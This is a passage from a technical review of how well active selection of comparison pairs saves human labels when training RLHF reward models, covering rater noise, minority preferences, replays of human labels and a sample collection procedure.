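Keeping each rater's vote, instead of only the majority label, takes no special method. Fang and colleagues train on the share of raters who preferred each output, which they call a soft label. For a 2–1 split, the Bradley-Terry loss on the soft label equals the average of the losses on the three separate votes. Majority labels are still useful for testing a reward model. On MultiPref, *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label per pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, and tests against the majority label.

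### When minority preferences count as noise

Majority voting also removes stable minority preferences from the labels, and more votes make this worse. Suppose 70% of raters think a short reply is 2 points better than a long one, and 30% think it is 2 points worse. A single random label favours the short reply 65% of the time. A majority vote of three raters favours it 72% of the time, and a vote of eleven 86%. With enough votes, nearly every label favours the short reply, and a language model tuned on these labels will give short replies to everyone, including the 30% who prefer long ones.

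Estimating β can also exclude the same people, though less obviously. Liu, Shi and Sun, Barnett and colleagues, and Freedman and colleagues all assume that raters share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Suppose a rater values accuracy as much as everyone else but prefers long replies where the others prefer short ones. Half of the pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length, always with a reward gap of 2. The rater agrees with the shared reward model on 88% of the accuracy pairs and 12% of the length pairs, which is 50% overall, so the fitted β is 0. The joint rule would treat this rater's answers as random and stop asking for them. Without those labels, the reward model moves further towards short replies, and other raters who prefer long ones also look less consistent. In PRISM, which includes people from many countries, a low β for a group may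 reflect unusual tastes as well as inattention.

The repeat check can catch this mistake, because the rater who likes long replies answers more consistently than one who picks at random. A developer who looks only at agreement with the reward model, an expert or the majority can't tell the two apart.

Filters for noisy labels carry the same risk. Pan and colleagues' method removes labels that contradict those on similar responses, and the share it removes equals the estimated noise rate. It would discard about 39% of the examples in HH. Pan and colleagues tested it by flipping labels at random in other datasets, so every flipped label was an error. In a dataset where a minority of raters consistently disagree with the rest, the contradictory labels would include that minority's honest answers.

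A developer who finds a stable split can fit separate reward weights for different groups, which requires records of who gave each label and enough labels from each group. The developer can also model each output's reward as a distribution, as Fang and colleagues do. With the second approach, long replies would get a large standard deviation, which shows that people differ about them but not who wants them. Either way, if a single model serves everyone, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. Freedman and colleagues leave that decision to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, because estimating β more accurately cannot resolve it.

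## Label savings in tests with simulated raters and AI judges

A fair test of a selection rule needs two collections, one with chosen pairs and one with random pairs, and ideally several repeats of each. With human raters, this would multiply the labeling that the rule is meant to reduce, so most researchers use simulated raters or AI judges. They then have to decide how the rater makes mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, uses two common versions, a Bradley-Terry rater and one that always picks the better option except when its answer is randomly flipped, at a rate of 0.1 or 0.15. Other tests use an AI judge's verdicts without adding noise.

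### Separating selection from online training

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the quality that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both replies, and the simulation picked the preferred one at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores. The simulation did not include careless reversals, fatigue or differences in taste between raters. They also used the simulated rater to measure quality, as its average probability of preferring the tuned model's reply to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

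The tenfold figure compares two whole systems that differ in more than how they choose pairs. The tests included four methods, all starting from the same model with nine billion parameters:

- **Offline RLHF** labels pairs of replies from the starting model, fits a reward model, and then tunes the language model.
- **Periodic RLHF** does the same, but every 25,600 labels it switches to replies from the latest tuned model and retrains.
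- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 labels. It generates sixteen replies to each prompt and labels two of them at random.
- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, but labels the pair on which the reward model's hundred heads disagree most.

Only the comparison between the last two methods isolates the effect of selection. Their reward models differ slightly, because information-directed exploration uses a small neural network where online RLHF uses a linear layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that the neural network did not help the other methods. They credit both online training and selection with enormous gains. However, they show the win rates only as curves and don't state how many labels online RLHF with random pairs needed to match their best method. Selection would have saved two thirds of the labels if that number was 60,000, or a fifth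 if it was 25,000.

Selection could help in this setting because a random pair of replies may give the same answer in different words. When asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the starting model produced several replies with the same content. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." If twelve of the sixteen replies to a prompt said "positive" and four said "neutral", a random pair would contain two different answers only 40% of the time. The other 60% of labels would go to pairs that differ only in wording.

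The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, to the win rates of offline RLHF and of their own method. They extended the curves and projected that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline method used. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent $b$ for their method has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.8 times the offline one, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

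### Two tests of rules that favour wide gaps

*Random Is Hard to Beat* also tested selection during online training but found no consistent gain in win rate. Its rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's replies are least predictable. From those prompts, it picks the pairs of replies with the widest implicit reward margin, which is the gap between the two replies' DPO scores under the current model.

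Unlike D-optimality, the margin rule does not account for the variance of the gap and gives priority to clear-cut pairs, whose labels provide little information about the gap. The rule also cannot rank pairs at the start of training, because the tuned model is then identical to the reference model and every margin is zero.

The tests used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as raters, with no added noise. Each result is an average over three runs. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the margin rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, language model and rater. It was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 rater, sometimes by a lot. For example, when GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness of Qwen3-1.7B, random selection reached a win rate of 85%, compared with 66% for the margin rule.

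The rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. On a GPU rented for $4 an hour, the extra time would cost about 19 cents per cycle. That is poor value when an AI judge supplies the labels almost for free, but the expense would matter less with paid experts.

Melikidze and colleagues also favoured wide gaps and found large savings. In their ActiveUltraFeedback tests, 30 language models answered each prompt. An AI judge scored the two chosen replies for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the reply with the higher average won. The random baseline's pairs came from the same 30 replies.

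The two proposed rules are double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB. DRTS draws plausible rewards from the posterior and pairs a reply that scores highest in one draw with a reply that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of how decisively one reply would beat the other. For each set of labels, the table shows the average improvement on four benchmarks of a language model tuned with DPO, and the improvement of a separately trained reward model.

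| Selection rule | Improvement of the tuned model | Improvement of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax (widest range of possible answers) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two promising replies) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | **0.339** |
| DeltaQwen (a large model against a small one) | **0.137** | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for tuned models and 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, Infomax did worse than random selection for tuning and no better for reward models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better tuned models than 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least 83%. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without selection, a saving of only a third.

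DeltaQwen is a useful check on the 83% figure because it needs no labels. It always pairs a reply from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. If a method with no labels gives the best tuned model, much of the benefit for DPO must come from training on strong contrasts, and little from learning what raters prefer. A reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs did much worse than one trained on random pairs. DeltaQwen also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while random selection did well with them if the dataset was large.

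The difference between the pools of replies probably explains why wide gaps helped in one study and not in the other. Melikidze and colleagues used replies from thirty models of different sizes, so the replies really differed in quality, and they estimated the gaps with a reward model trained on the labels. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, all replies came from one small model, and the gap estimates came from that same model as it trained, so a wide gap may mostly reflect what the model had already learned. That study's selection rule also skipped prompts with predictable replies, whereas Melikidze and colleagues labelled a pair for every prompt.

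### How much room the base model leaves

Selection cannot save many labels if the model has little left to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this with their CoAct method on mathematics and physics questions. GPT-5 acted as the rater and saw the correct answers, so its labels should contain few errors. Each method received 300 labels per round for four rounds.

With Llama3-8B as the base model, the full method beat random selection by 9.0 percentage points on GSM8K (primary-school maths problems), 2.4 points on the harder MATH benchmark and 6.4 points on the physics questions. But the full method also trained the model on pairs it had labelled itself and new questions it had generated. Without these additions, the differences were 1.8, −0.1 and 3.9 points. Most of the gain in maths therefore came from the extra training data, while most of the gain in physics came from selection.

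A simpler rule from the same tests did better with no extra data. It combines the entropy of the model's replies with uncertainty about which reply is better. On GSM8K, by 900 labels it had passed the final score that random selection reached with 1,200, a saving of at least 25%. But the results table has no error bars, so a lead of a point or two could be chance.

With Qwen3-4B, the final scores on GSM8K were only 1.3 points apart. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger base models, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* also attributes its result to how much modern models know before tuning. But Qwen3-4B answered 88% of the GSM8K questions correctly before tuning, which left little room for improvement. On the physics questions it started at 36%, and the simpler rule finished 8.4 points ahead of random selection, a larger lead than on Llama3-8B, which started at only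 8%. Room for improvement on the task therefore seems to predict how much selection helps better than the strength of the base model does. It doesn't guarantee a benefit, though, since on MATH, where Qwen3-4B started at 69%, random selection finished slightly ahead of all three rules that only selected pairs.

Selection may also make training more stable. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained for harmlessness. When the rater was Beaver, a safety-focused reward model, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection and rose by 0.1 under the margin rule. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under the margin rule.

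These averages rest on very few runs. The standard deviation in the Beaver test was 15.9 points, which would fit three runs in which one lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. The margin rule did not always prevent a collapse. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both methods when a third reward model, Skywork, was the rater. Also on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under the margin rule when DeBERTa was the rater. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random selection and three with the rule.

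Win rates alone can hide such failures. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver rater, the sampled replies got shorter until all were empty, while the win rate rose above 70%.

### What happens when raters make more mistakes

None of these language-model tests compares selected pairs with random ones at different flip rates or levels of rater consistency. A calculation with a single-feature reward model shows why changing either could change the results a lot. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 1, 1.81, 2.40 and 4, and the developer wants to estimate the feature's weight to a given precision. The table shows how many labels three selection rules need, as a percentage of what random selection needs. It assumes the developer knows β and ε when fitting the model.

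| Rater | Best gap for this rater | Always a gap of 2.40 | Always the widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, ε = 0 | 75% | 75% | 116% |
| β = 1, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 78% | 383% |
| β = 0.5, ε = 0 | 54% | 88% | 54% |

Careless reversals make a good selection rule slightly more valuable, because random selection wastes more labels on clear-cut pairs. But a rule that always picks the pair with the widest gap needs almost four times as many labels as random selection when the rater makes careless reversals, though it saves nearly half the labels when the rater has low consistency. A test that adds "noise" without distinguishing the two could therefore make this rule look much better or much worse than random selection.

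The closest experiment is on classification. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared random selection with labelling the examples whose predicted class probabilities were closest to 50–50. The model was logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features, but the labels were for single examples, not pairs. The three datasets contained measurements of breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Uy ran each test 100 times, with flip rates from 0 to 0.3 and budgets from 20 to 120 labels, of which the first 20 were always correct.

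Without noise, the rule raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged across budgets. Its advantage shrank in some conditions as the flip rate rose, but its average advantage never fell below zero. This matches the theory that reversals at a constant rate do the least harm on near-ties.

Uy also tested errors that were more common on hard examples. On the tumour data, these reduced the lead by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than errors at a constant rate did, at flip rates from 0.025 to 0.2. The other two datasets showed no such effect. To test whether it mattered where the errors fell or only how many there were, Uy raised the constant flip rate until the rule collected about as many wrong labels as it had with errors concentrated on hard examples. Errors on hard examples then did no detectable extra harm, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two flip rates. The main danger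 for this kind of rule is therefore probably collecting more wrong labels.

Near-ties could still be the wrong pairs to choose if raters' error rate is much higher on them than on other pairs. Suppose raters reverse 30% of their answers on ties but only 2% at a gap of 2. A label then carries 0.040 of information about the gap at the tie and 0.087 at the gap of 2, so the tie is less informative, although it is usually more so. Uy's tests probably understate this risk for preference comparisons, because their noise-free labels were correct even for the hardest examples, whereas a Bradley-Terry rater answers a near-tie almost at random even before any errors are added.

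The size of the saving also depends on the number of labels collected and the metric used. On the tumour data without noise, the rule's lead peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 points with 400. On the telescope data at 120 labels, the rule raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks examples, by 2.2 points. That drop in ranking quality is a concern for reward models, which are used to rank outputs.

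#### Where the errors fall

Li and colleagues varied how many comparisons between clips of simulated robots were mislabeled, and which ones. They did not compare selected pairs with random ones, but their results show how errors might affect a rule that favors error-prone pairs. They trained the robots with a method designed to filter out wrong labels. In three walking and running tasks with a flip rate of 0.1, errors linked to features of the clips led to lower final scores than reversals at a constant rate in 20 of 24 cases. At a flip rate of 0.2, they did so in only 11.

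Concentrating errors on the closest pairs had mixed effects. With 30% of labels reversed, the running robot's score fell from 473 with reversals at a constant rate across pairs to 182 with reversals on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. The same change raised the walking robot's score from 363 to 498, but its scores varied widely over five runs in both conditions, so the rise may be due to chance.

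A rater's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes will do. A real AI judge, a small vision-language model, compared pairs of images from a task in which a cart balances a pole. It gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly when the two images were very similar. The cart still learned to balance the pole fairly well and finished with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random.

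Other robot tests show that selection can help or fail for reasons unrelated to rater errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with several kinds of simulated rater, found that rules based on entropy or disagreement beat random selection, even though the raters judged more of the selected pairs "equally good". Rules that only spread the comparisons over the available clips did no better than random selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size of the budget gave only a modest gain, and clip length mattered more. In Zhou and Biyik's tests with error-free raters on 12 tasks, their own method did worse on average with selected pairs than with random ones, because selection failed badly on two tasks.

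### Why the results conflict

| Test | Rater and noise | Candidate pool | Baseline | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model with Bradley-Terry answers | 16 replies per prompt from the model in training | Offline RLHF; also online RLHF with random pairs | Under 20,000 against 200,000 | At least 90% fewer than offline RLHF; no figure for selection alone |
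| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Reward models and GPT-5, no added noise | Replies from the model in training | Random pairs from the same pool | Same for both methods | Random selection ahead in 17 of 27 combinations |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge, no added noise | Replies from 30 models | Random pairs from the same pool | 5,000–10,000 against 60,000 for tuning | At least 83% fewer for DPO; about a third fewer for reward models |
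| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Replies from the model in training | Random pairs | 1,200 | CoAct's selection alone: between −0.1 and 3.9 points on Llama3-8B |
| Uy | Correct classes with flip rates of 0–0.3 | Single examples from three datasets | Random examples from the same pool | 20–120 | 1.1–1.8 points without noise; average lead never below zero |
| Li and colleagues | Scripted rater with flip rates of 0.1–0.4 | Clips of simulated robots | No comparison with random selection | 1,000–80,000 | Position of errors often matters as much as their number |

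The results of Asghari and colleagues conflict most sharply with those of *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Both studies trained online and drew candidates from the model being trained, so neither factor can explain the conflict. The selection rules are a more likely cause. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs for which their reward model's predictions were uncertain, while the margin rule selects pairs for which the current model already strongly favors one response. Asghari and colleagues also used a separate reward model to guide both selection and tuning, and their results were much worse when they tuned the language model without one, as DPO does.

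Comparing an online selection method with an offline baseline can overstate the benefit of selection. The offline baseline keeps labelling replies from the starting model, while the online method labels the better replies that the model learns to write. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that these newer replies are so informative that random pairs are enough. A developer could therefore get some of the gain over offline RLHF by training online with random pairs.

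Other differences come from how the labels are used. DPO did well with strong contrasts between good and bad replies, even when it was predictable which reply was better. A reward model also has to rank replies of similar quality, and random pairs from a varied pool already provide a reasonable mix for that. This may be why Melikidze and colleagues found such different savings when the same labels were used for DPO and for reward models.

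Rater noise probably explains little of the conflict, since the AI judges in these tests added no deliberate errors and the Bradley-Terry rater had a fixed consistency. But noise does limit how far the results apply to people. The wide-gap rules that worked well for DPO were tested with a judge that scored each reply separately and compared the averages. A careless human rater would reverse even some clear-cut answers, and the calculation above suggests that such labels would give poor estimates of the gaps.

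### The basis of the 80% saving

The Stanford course slides claim that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the annotation cost, but they give no source. Some of their plots show faster learning with Fisher information or D-optimal selection than with random selection, but the slides don't give the label counts needed to calculate a saving. The closest figure is that pretrained visual features let robots learn from "5–10x fewer" demonstrations. Five times fewer would be an 80% saving, but in demonstrations rather than comparisons, and it would come from pretraining.

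Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration for language models at twofold to fivefold, and a fivefold gain is an 80% saving in labels. The saving for DPO with 30 models was above 80%, but the savings of about a third for reward models and at least a quarter on GSM8K were well below it. If a developer budgeted for an 80% saving on a reward model but got the saving Melikidze and colleagues found, they would have bought less than a third of the labels they needed.

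## Label savings in tests with human judgements

Researchers test selection rules on human judgements in two ways. In a live test, people judge the pairs that the rule picks. In a replay, researchers take a large set of pairs that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and let the rule choose which ones to uncover. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues' user studies were live. Replays are cheaper because they need no new raters, and researchers can rerun them many times with different random starts.

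### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses real answers, including raters' mistakes and differences in taste, but the raters gave them under different conditions from those the rule being tested would create. A rule that favours near-ties can tire raters by showing them many in a row. A replay misses this extra fatigue because its labels for those pairs come from sessions that also included easy ones. If the rule instead picks questions that people find easier than average, the replay can overstate fatigue.

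Replays can't supply new answers either. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule keeps returning to a pair until its order is clear, but the dataset they tested it on, HH, has only one label per pair. Returning to a pair therefore can't correct a wrong label or show what a different rater would have said. The pool of pairs is also fixed. If it contains 10,000 pairs and the budget is 9,000, any two selections share at least 8,000 pairs, so the choice of rule can make little difference.

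The test labels are as inconsistent as the training labels. Raters usually agree with each other 60–75% of the time, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). If all pairs were equally hard, each label would match the better output 72–85% of the time, so even a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would score only 72–85%. A real gain of one percentage point in accuracy would raise the measured score by 0.45 to 0.71 points. A small measured lead in a replay can therefore reflect a larger real one. But rerunning a replay reuses the same answers, so the error bars don't show how much the result would change with other raters.

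### An advantage that disappeared with human labels

Zhou and Biyik tested the same five methods on the same 12 robot tasks, first with simulated answers and then with human ones. The tasks come from D4RL, a collection of movements recorded in simulation, and include running robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. With simulated answers, each task had a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. Every method started with 8 labels and collected 60 more one at a time, with pairs chosen either at random or by information gain. They then measured how well the reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other pairs.

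One passage in the paper describes the simulated rater as always preferring the clip with the higher reward, but the listed settings are for a Bradley-Terry rater with a β of 7, who picked the worse clip in roughly 5–15% of comparisons. The tests mentioned earlier, in which selection by disagreement failed badly on two tasks, presumably used the same answers.

The score is the average log-likelihood, or the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual answer. Zhou and Biyik calculated the normalised area under the learning curve, so a method scores higher for learning early as well as for finishing well. The table shows the difference between selected and random pairs over 12 runs with simulated answers.

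| How the method represents uncertainty | Selected minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain on the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selection clearly helped the ensemble, but the filter's small gain could be due to chance. The filter scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used selected pairs. Even with random pairs, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selected pairs. A developer using the ensemble would therefore have gained more by switching to the filter than by selecting pairs.

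These differences can't be converted into a number of labels saved, and they may have little effect on how well the robots perform. When Zhou and Biyik trained robot controllers on the reward models from the five active methods, the controllers all performed similarly, and either as well as or slightly worse than controllers trained on the true reward.

For the human test, Zhou and Biyik used crowd-sourced labels from Uni-RLHF, a public platform and benchmark for human feedback. They ran all five methods on all 12 tasks, with 5 runs per task instead of 12. No method predicted the labels well, and none did better with selected pairs than with random ones. The appendix shows this only as curves averaged over the tasks, so losses on some tasks could hide benefits on others.

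This result adds little about the filter, whose advantage was already hard to tell from chance with more runs and cleaner answers. The loss of the ensemble's advantage is more informative, although noisy test labels would have shrunk that advantage. Suppose the simulated rater errs on 10% of pairs and the crowd on 25%, with every pair equally hard. A model that always predicts 50% has a log-likelihood of −0.69 in both cases. The best possible model reaches −0.33 with the simulated rater but only −0.56 with the crowd, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.37 to 0.13. An advantage of 0.12 that shrank in proportion would fall to about 0.04, which might be too small to detect in five runs.

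### Savings on summaries of Reddit posts

Replays with language models have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble to choose among pairs of summaries with human labels, and neither of the two rules they tried gave a significant improvement. The first rule picked a member of the ensemble at random and selected the data point to which it gave the highest reward. The second selected the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

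Melo and colleagues got a better result with human comparisons of summaries. Their selection rule, BAL-PM, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out pairs. The pool contained 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained an ensemble of small networks on features from a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. BAL-PM chose 320 pairs at a time, for up to about 24,000 labels, and the researchers retrained the ensemble from scratch after each batch. If they measured the 33% saving at the end of the run, about 16,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM gave the same log-likelihood as 24,000 random ones.

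BALD, the plain information gain rule, did no better than random selection on the same data. It scores each pair separately, and the scores don't change until the batch is complete. The 92,858 pairs cover only about 14,000 posts, and when the reward model is uncertain about one pair of summaries of a post, it is often uncertain about that post's other pairs. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and some posts appeared more than ten times in one batch.

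BAL-PM adds a term that favours posts unlike those already chosen. Its score for a pair with prompt $x$ is

$$\text{information gain} + 0.01\,\big[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)\big].$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual posts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of $x$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen prompt nearby lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. Suppose two pairs have information gains of 0.050 and 0.045, and their posts are equally unusual. If the batch already contains one prompt near the first pair and none near the second, the scores become 0.040 and 0.045, and the rule selects the second pair. Updating the counts after every choice takes little computation,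 whereas updating the information gain would require new labels and retraining.

Melo and colleagues also tested a version without information gain, and it did worse than the full rule, so diversity alone was not enough. Three rules that made BALD's batches more varied by adding randomness to the choice also did worse. When the researchers replaced information gain with the entropy of the predicted answer, the rule did much worse. This is direct evidence, from human labels, that a selection rule should not choose comparisons merely because their answers are unpredictable.

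#### How far the figures carry

The paper also reports a 68% saving in labels on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. All the training labels came from Reddit, and the 2,284 news pairs were used only for testing. The figure therefore measures how quickly a reward model trained on one kind of text becomes useful on another, not how many labels a developer would save when collecting comparisons of news summaries. BALD also beat random selection on this test, though BAL-PM did better as the number of labels grew.

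Melo and colleagues report that a model trained on 24,000 selected labels matched one trained on the full dataset, using 74% fewer labels. They don't compare it with a model trained on a random sample of the same size, which may also have come close, so the 33% figure is the fairer measure of what selection achieved.

The 33% figure still leaves out 33,083 labelled validation pairs, which Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training after each batch and to set the weight of the diversity term. Including them would bring the totals to about 49,000 and 57,000, a saving of 14%. A developer would use a much smaller validation set, so the true saving is probably closer to 33%. The results also seem fairly insensitive to the weight, since values ten times larger or smaller still worked well.

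The pool probably helped too, because it has almost seven pairs per post and random selection often picks posts it has already used. If every post had the same number of pairs, 14,000 random labels would cover only about 9,300 of the 14,000 posts. A developer who generates one pair for each prompt should expect a smaller benefit from the diversity term because no prompt can be picked twice, though near-identical prompts could still cause some repetition.

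Selection also did better than random pairs in two replays covered in earlier sections. Zhao and Jun found this on HH, and Liu, Shi and Sun found it on PRISM when the rule chose raters as well as pairs.

### A collapse on emotion labels

Emotion labelling is similarly subjective. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, replayed labels from GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people assigned Reddit comments to 28 categories. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model and drew 30 samples of the layer's weights to represent uncertainty. Each rule selected 500 comments per round for 20 rounds, or 10,000 in total.

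| Selection rule | Final accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.461, 0.457, 0.457 |
| Random | 0.456, 0.453, 0.454 |
| BALD | 0.297, 0.084, 0.201 |

Two of the BALD runs did much worse than a model that always answers "neutral", the label on about a third of the training comments. Selecting by entropy beat random selection by less than half a percentage point on average, so it saved hardly any labels either.

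Inoshita and Ueno blame the rare categories. Their training set has 14,219 neutral comments but only 77 that express grief, and BALD concentrated on rare emotions because its rule did nothing to make batches diverse. A model trained on such a sample learns the wrong frequencies for the emotions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with a version of BALD that balances the categories.

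Preference comparisons have only two answers, and swapping the order of the outputs turns one into the other, so neither needs to be rare. This part of the failure is therefore unlikely to carry over. Lack of diversity remains a problem, as the repeated Reddit posts in Melo and colleagues' BALD batches show.

The collapse also shows that an uncertainty estimate can do well on one test and badly on another. The model's estimate of randomness in the answers, broken down by emotion, had a rank correlation of 0.49 with actual disagreement between raters, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble. The model was also the best of the four models Inoshita and Ueno tested at flagging its own mistakes.

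### Possible reasons for the failures

**Repetitive batches** are the best-tested explanation. In Melo and colleagues' replay, adding the diversity term turned a rule with no advantage into one that saved a third of the labels, and it improved two other uncertainty scores as well. But repetition within batches can't explain Zhou and Biyik's result, because their methods chose one pair at a time and updated the reward model after every label.

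**Weak features or poor uncertainty estimates.** Gleave and Irving checked their ensemble on artificial data where they knew how much randomness the answers contained. Even in the best case, they found only a weak correlation, which they think is probably why selection failed. Better features alone don't seem to solve the problem. When Melo and colleagues repeated their test with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reward models became much more accurate, but BALD still had no advantage over random selection and BAL-PM's saving stayed at 31–33%. Zhou and Biyik didn't test different features on the human labels.

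**A wrong noise model.** Zhou and Biyik's filter assumes that each label has a noise variance of 0.07, the variance for a rater who errs about 8% of the time. They chose this value for simulated answers and found the filter sensitive to it. When they set the noise too low, the reward model improved for a few labels and then got steadily worse. If the crowd errs on 25% of pairs, the variance is 0.19, and the filter gives each label almost three times its proper weight. They don't report adjusting the value for the human labels. Leaving it unchanged could have harmed the filter, but the other four methods also failed, and they don't use this setting.

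Models can misjudge human noise in other ways. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with the votes of several people per image. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24–0.55. On half the images in CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, all eight models agreed but people did not. That share overstates the problem, because 51 people labelled each image and a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. If each person mislabelled a random 1% of images, about 40% would have at least one dissenting vote.

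A model that predicts raters' choices too confidently also overestimates information gain. For the disputed pair in the earlier example, with predictions of 95% and 5%, the rule calculates an expected gain of 0.71 bits from a label. If raters actually split 70–30 in favour of the better output, the label provides 0.12 bits. The rule then selects such a pair over others with more modest but accurate predictions. None of the replays on preference labels varied the assumed flip rate or rater consistency to see whether selection improved.

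**Several raters treated as one.** Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd's preferences had several peaks, which their methods could not represent. They didn't test this, for example by comparing selection on one person's labels with selection on labels from several people. A mixture of tastes would explain why every reward model predicted the labels poorly, but it also hurts random selection. Melo and colleagues also pooled labels from raters who often disagreed, and their rule still saved a third of the labels. So pooling doesn't always remove the benefit of choosing comparisons, but it may when people disagree about what a good movement looks like and the label budget is tiny.

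The label budget may have been too small in the human test. With simulated answers, 60 chosen labels were enough for selection to help the ensemble, but each human label may contain less information. If a rater errs on 10% of pairs, a label provides at most 0.53 bits about which clip is better. At an error rate of 25%, the maximum is 0.19 bits, so it would take about 170 labels to provide as much information as 60 labels at the 10% rate. Zhou and Biyik didn't run the human test with a larger budget. On TL;DR, BALD had no advantage even with thousands of labels, but its batches were repetitive, so that result is weak evidence about whether 170 well-chosen labels would have helped in the robot test.

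## Running a collection and checking that selection pays

Published savings range from nothing to more than 80%, so a developer cannot look up what a selection rule will save on a new task. However, the developer can measure the saving during the collection and switch to random pairs if the rule isn't helping. In an invented example, a developer has 4,000 prompts, pays $2 per label, and would need 20,000 random labels to train a good enough reward model. A collection with selection could go as follows.

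1. Build a varied pool. Use prompts like the ones people really send, generate eight outputs for each, and delete near-copies. This gives up to 112,000 pairs. Keep unusual outputs as well as typical ones. In simulations by Han and colleagues, choosing outputs in proportion to how likely the language model was to write them worked badly.
2. Label a random pilot of 2,000 pairs, and ask the same raters about 600 of them again, with the outputs in reverse order. Also label a random test set of 2,000 pairs, on prompts that never enter the pool.
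3. Fit the reward model and the noise together. If rater $j$ has consistency $\beta_j$ and flip rate $\varepsilon_j$, the chance of preferring A is $\varepsilon_j + (1-2\varepsilon_j)\,\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$. Fix one rater's β at 1 to set the unit, and use group averages for raters with few labels.
4. Choose a selection rule that fits the goal, for example D-optimality if tuning will depend on the sizes of the reward gaps.
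5. Select 2,000 pairs with the rule, avoiding near-duplicates.
6. Add a control arm of 600 random pairs from the same pool. Mix them in so that the same raters judge both kinds in the same sessions without knowing which is which.
7. Refit the reward model and the noise, recompute the features and scores, and return to step 5.
8. Stop when another batch would cost more than the improvement is worth.

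### Filling a batch

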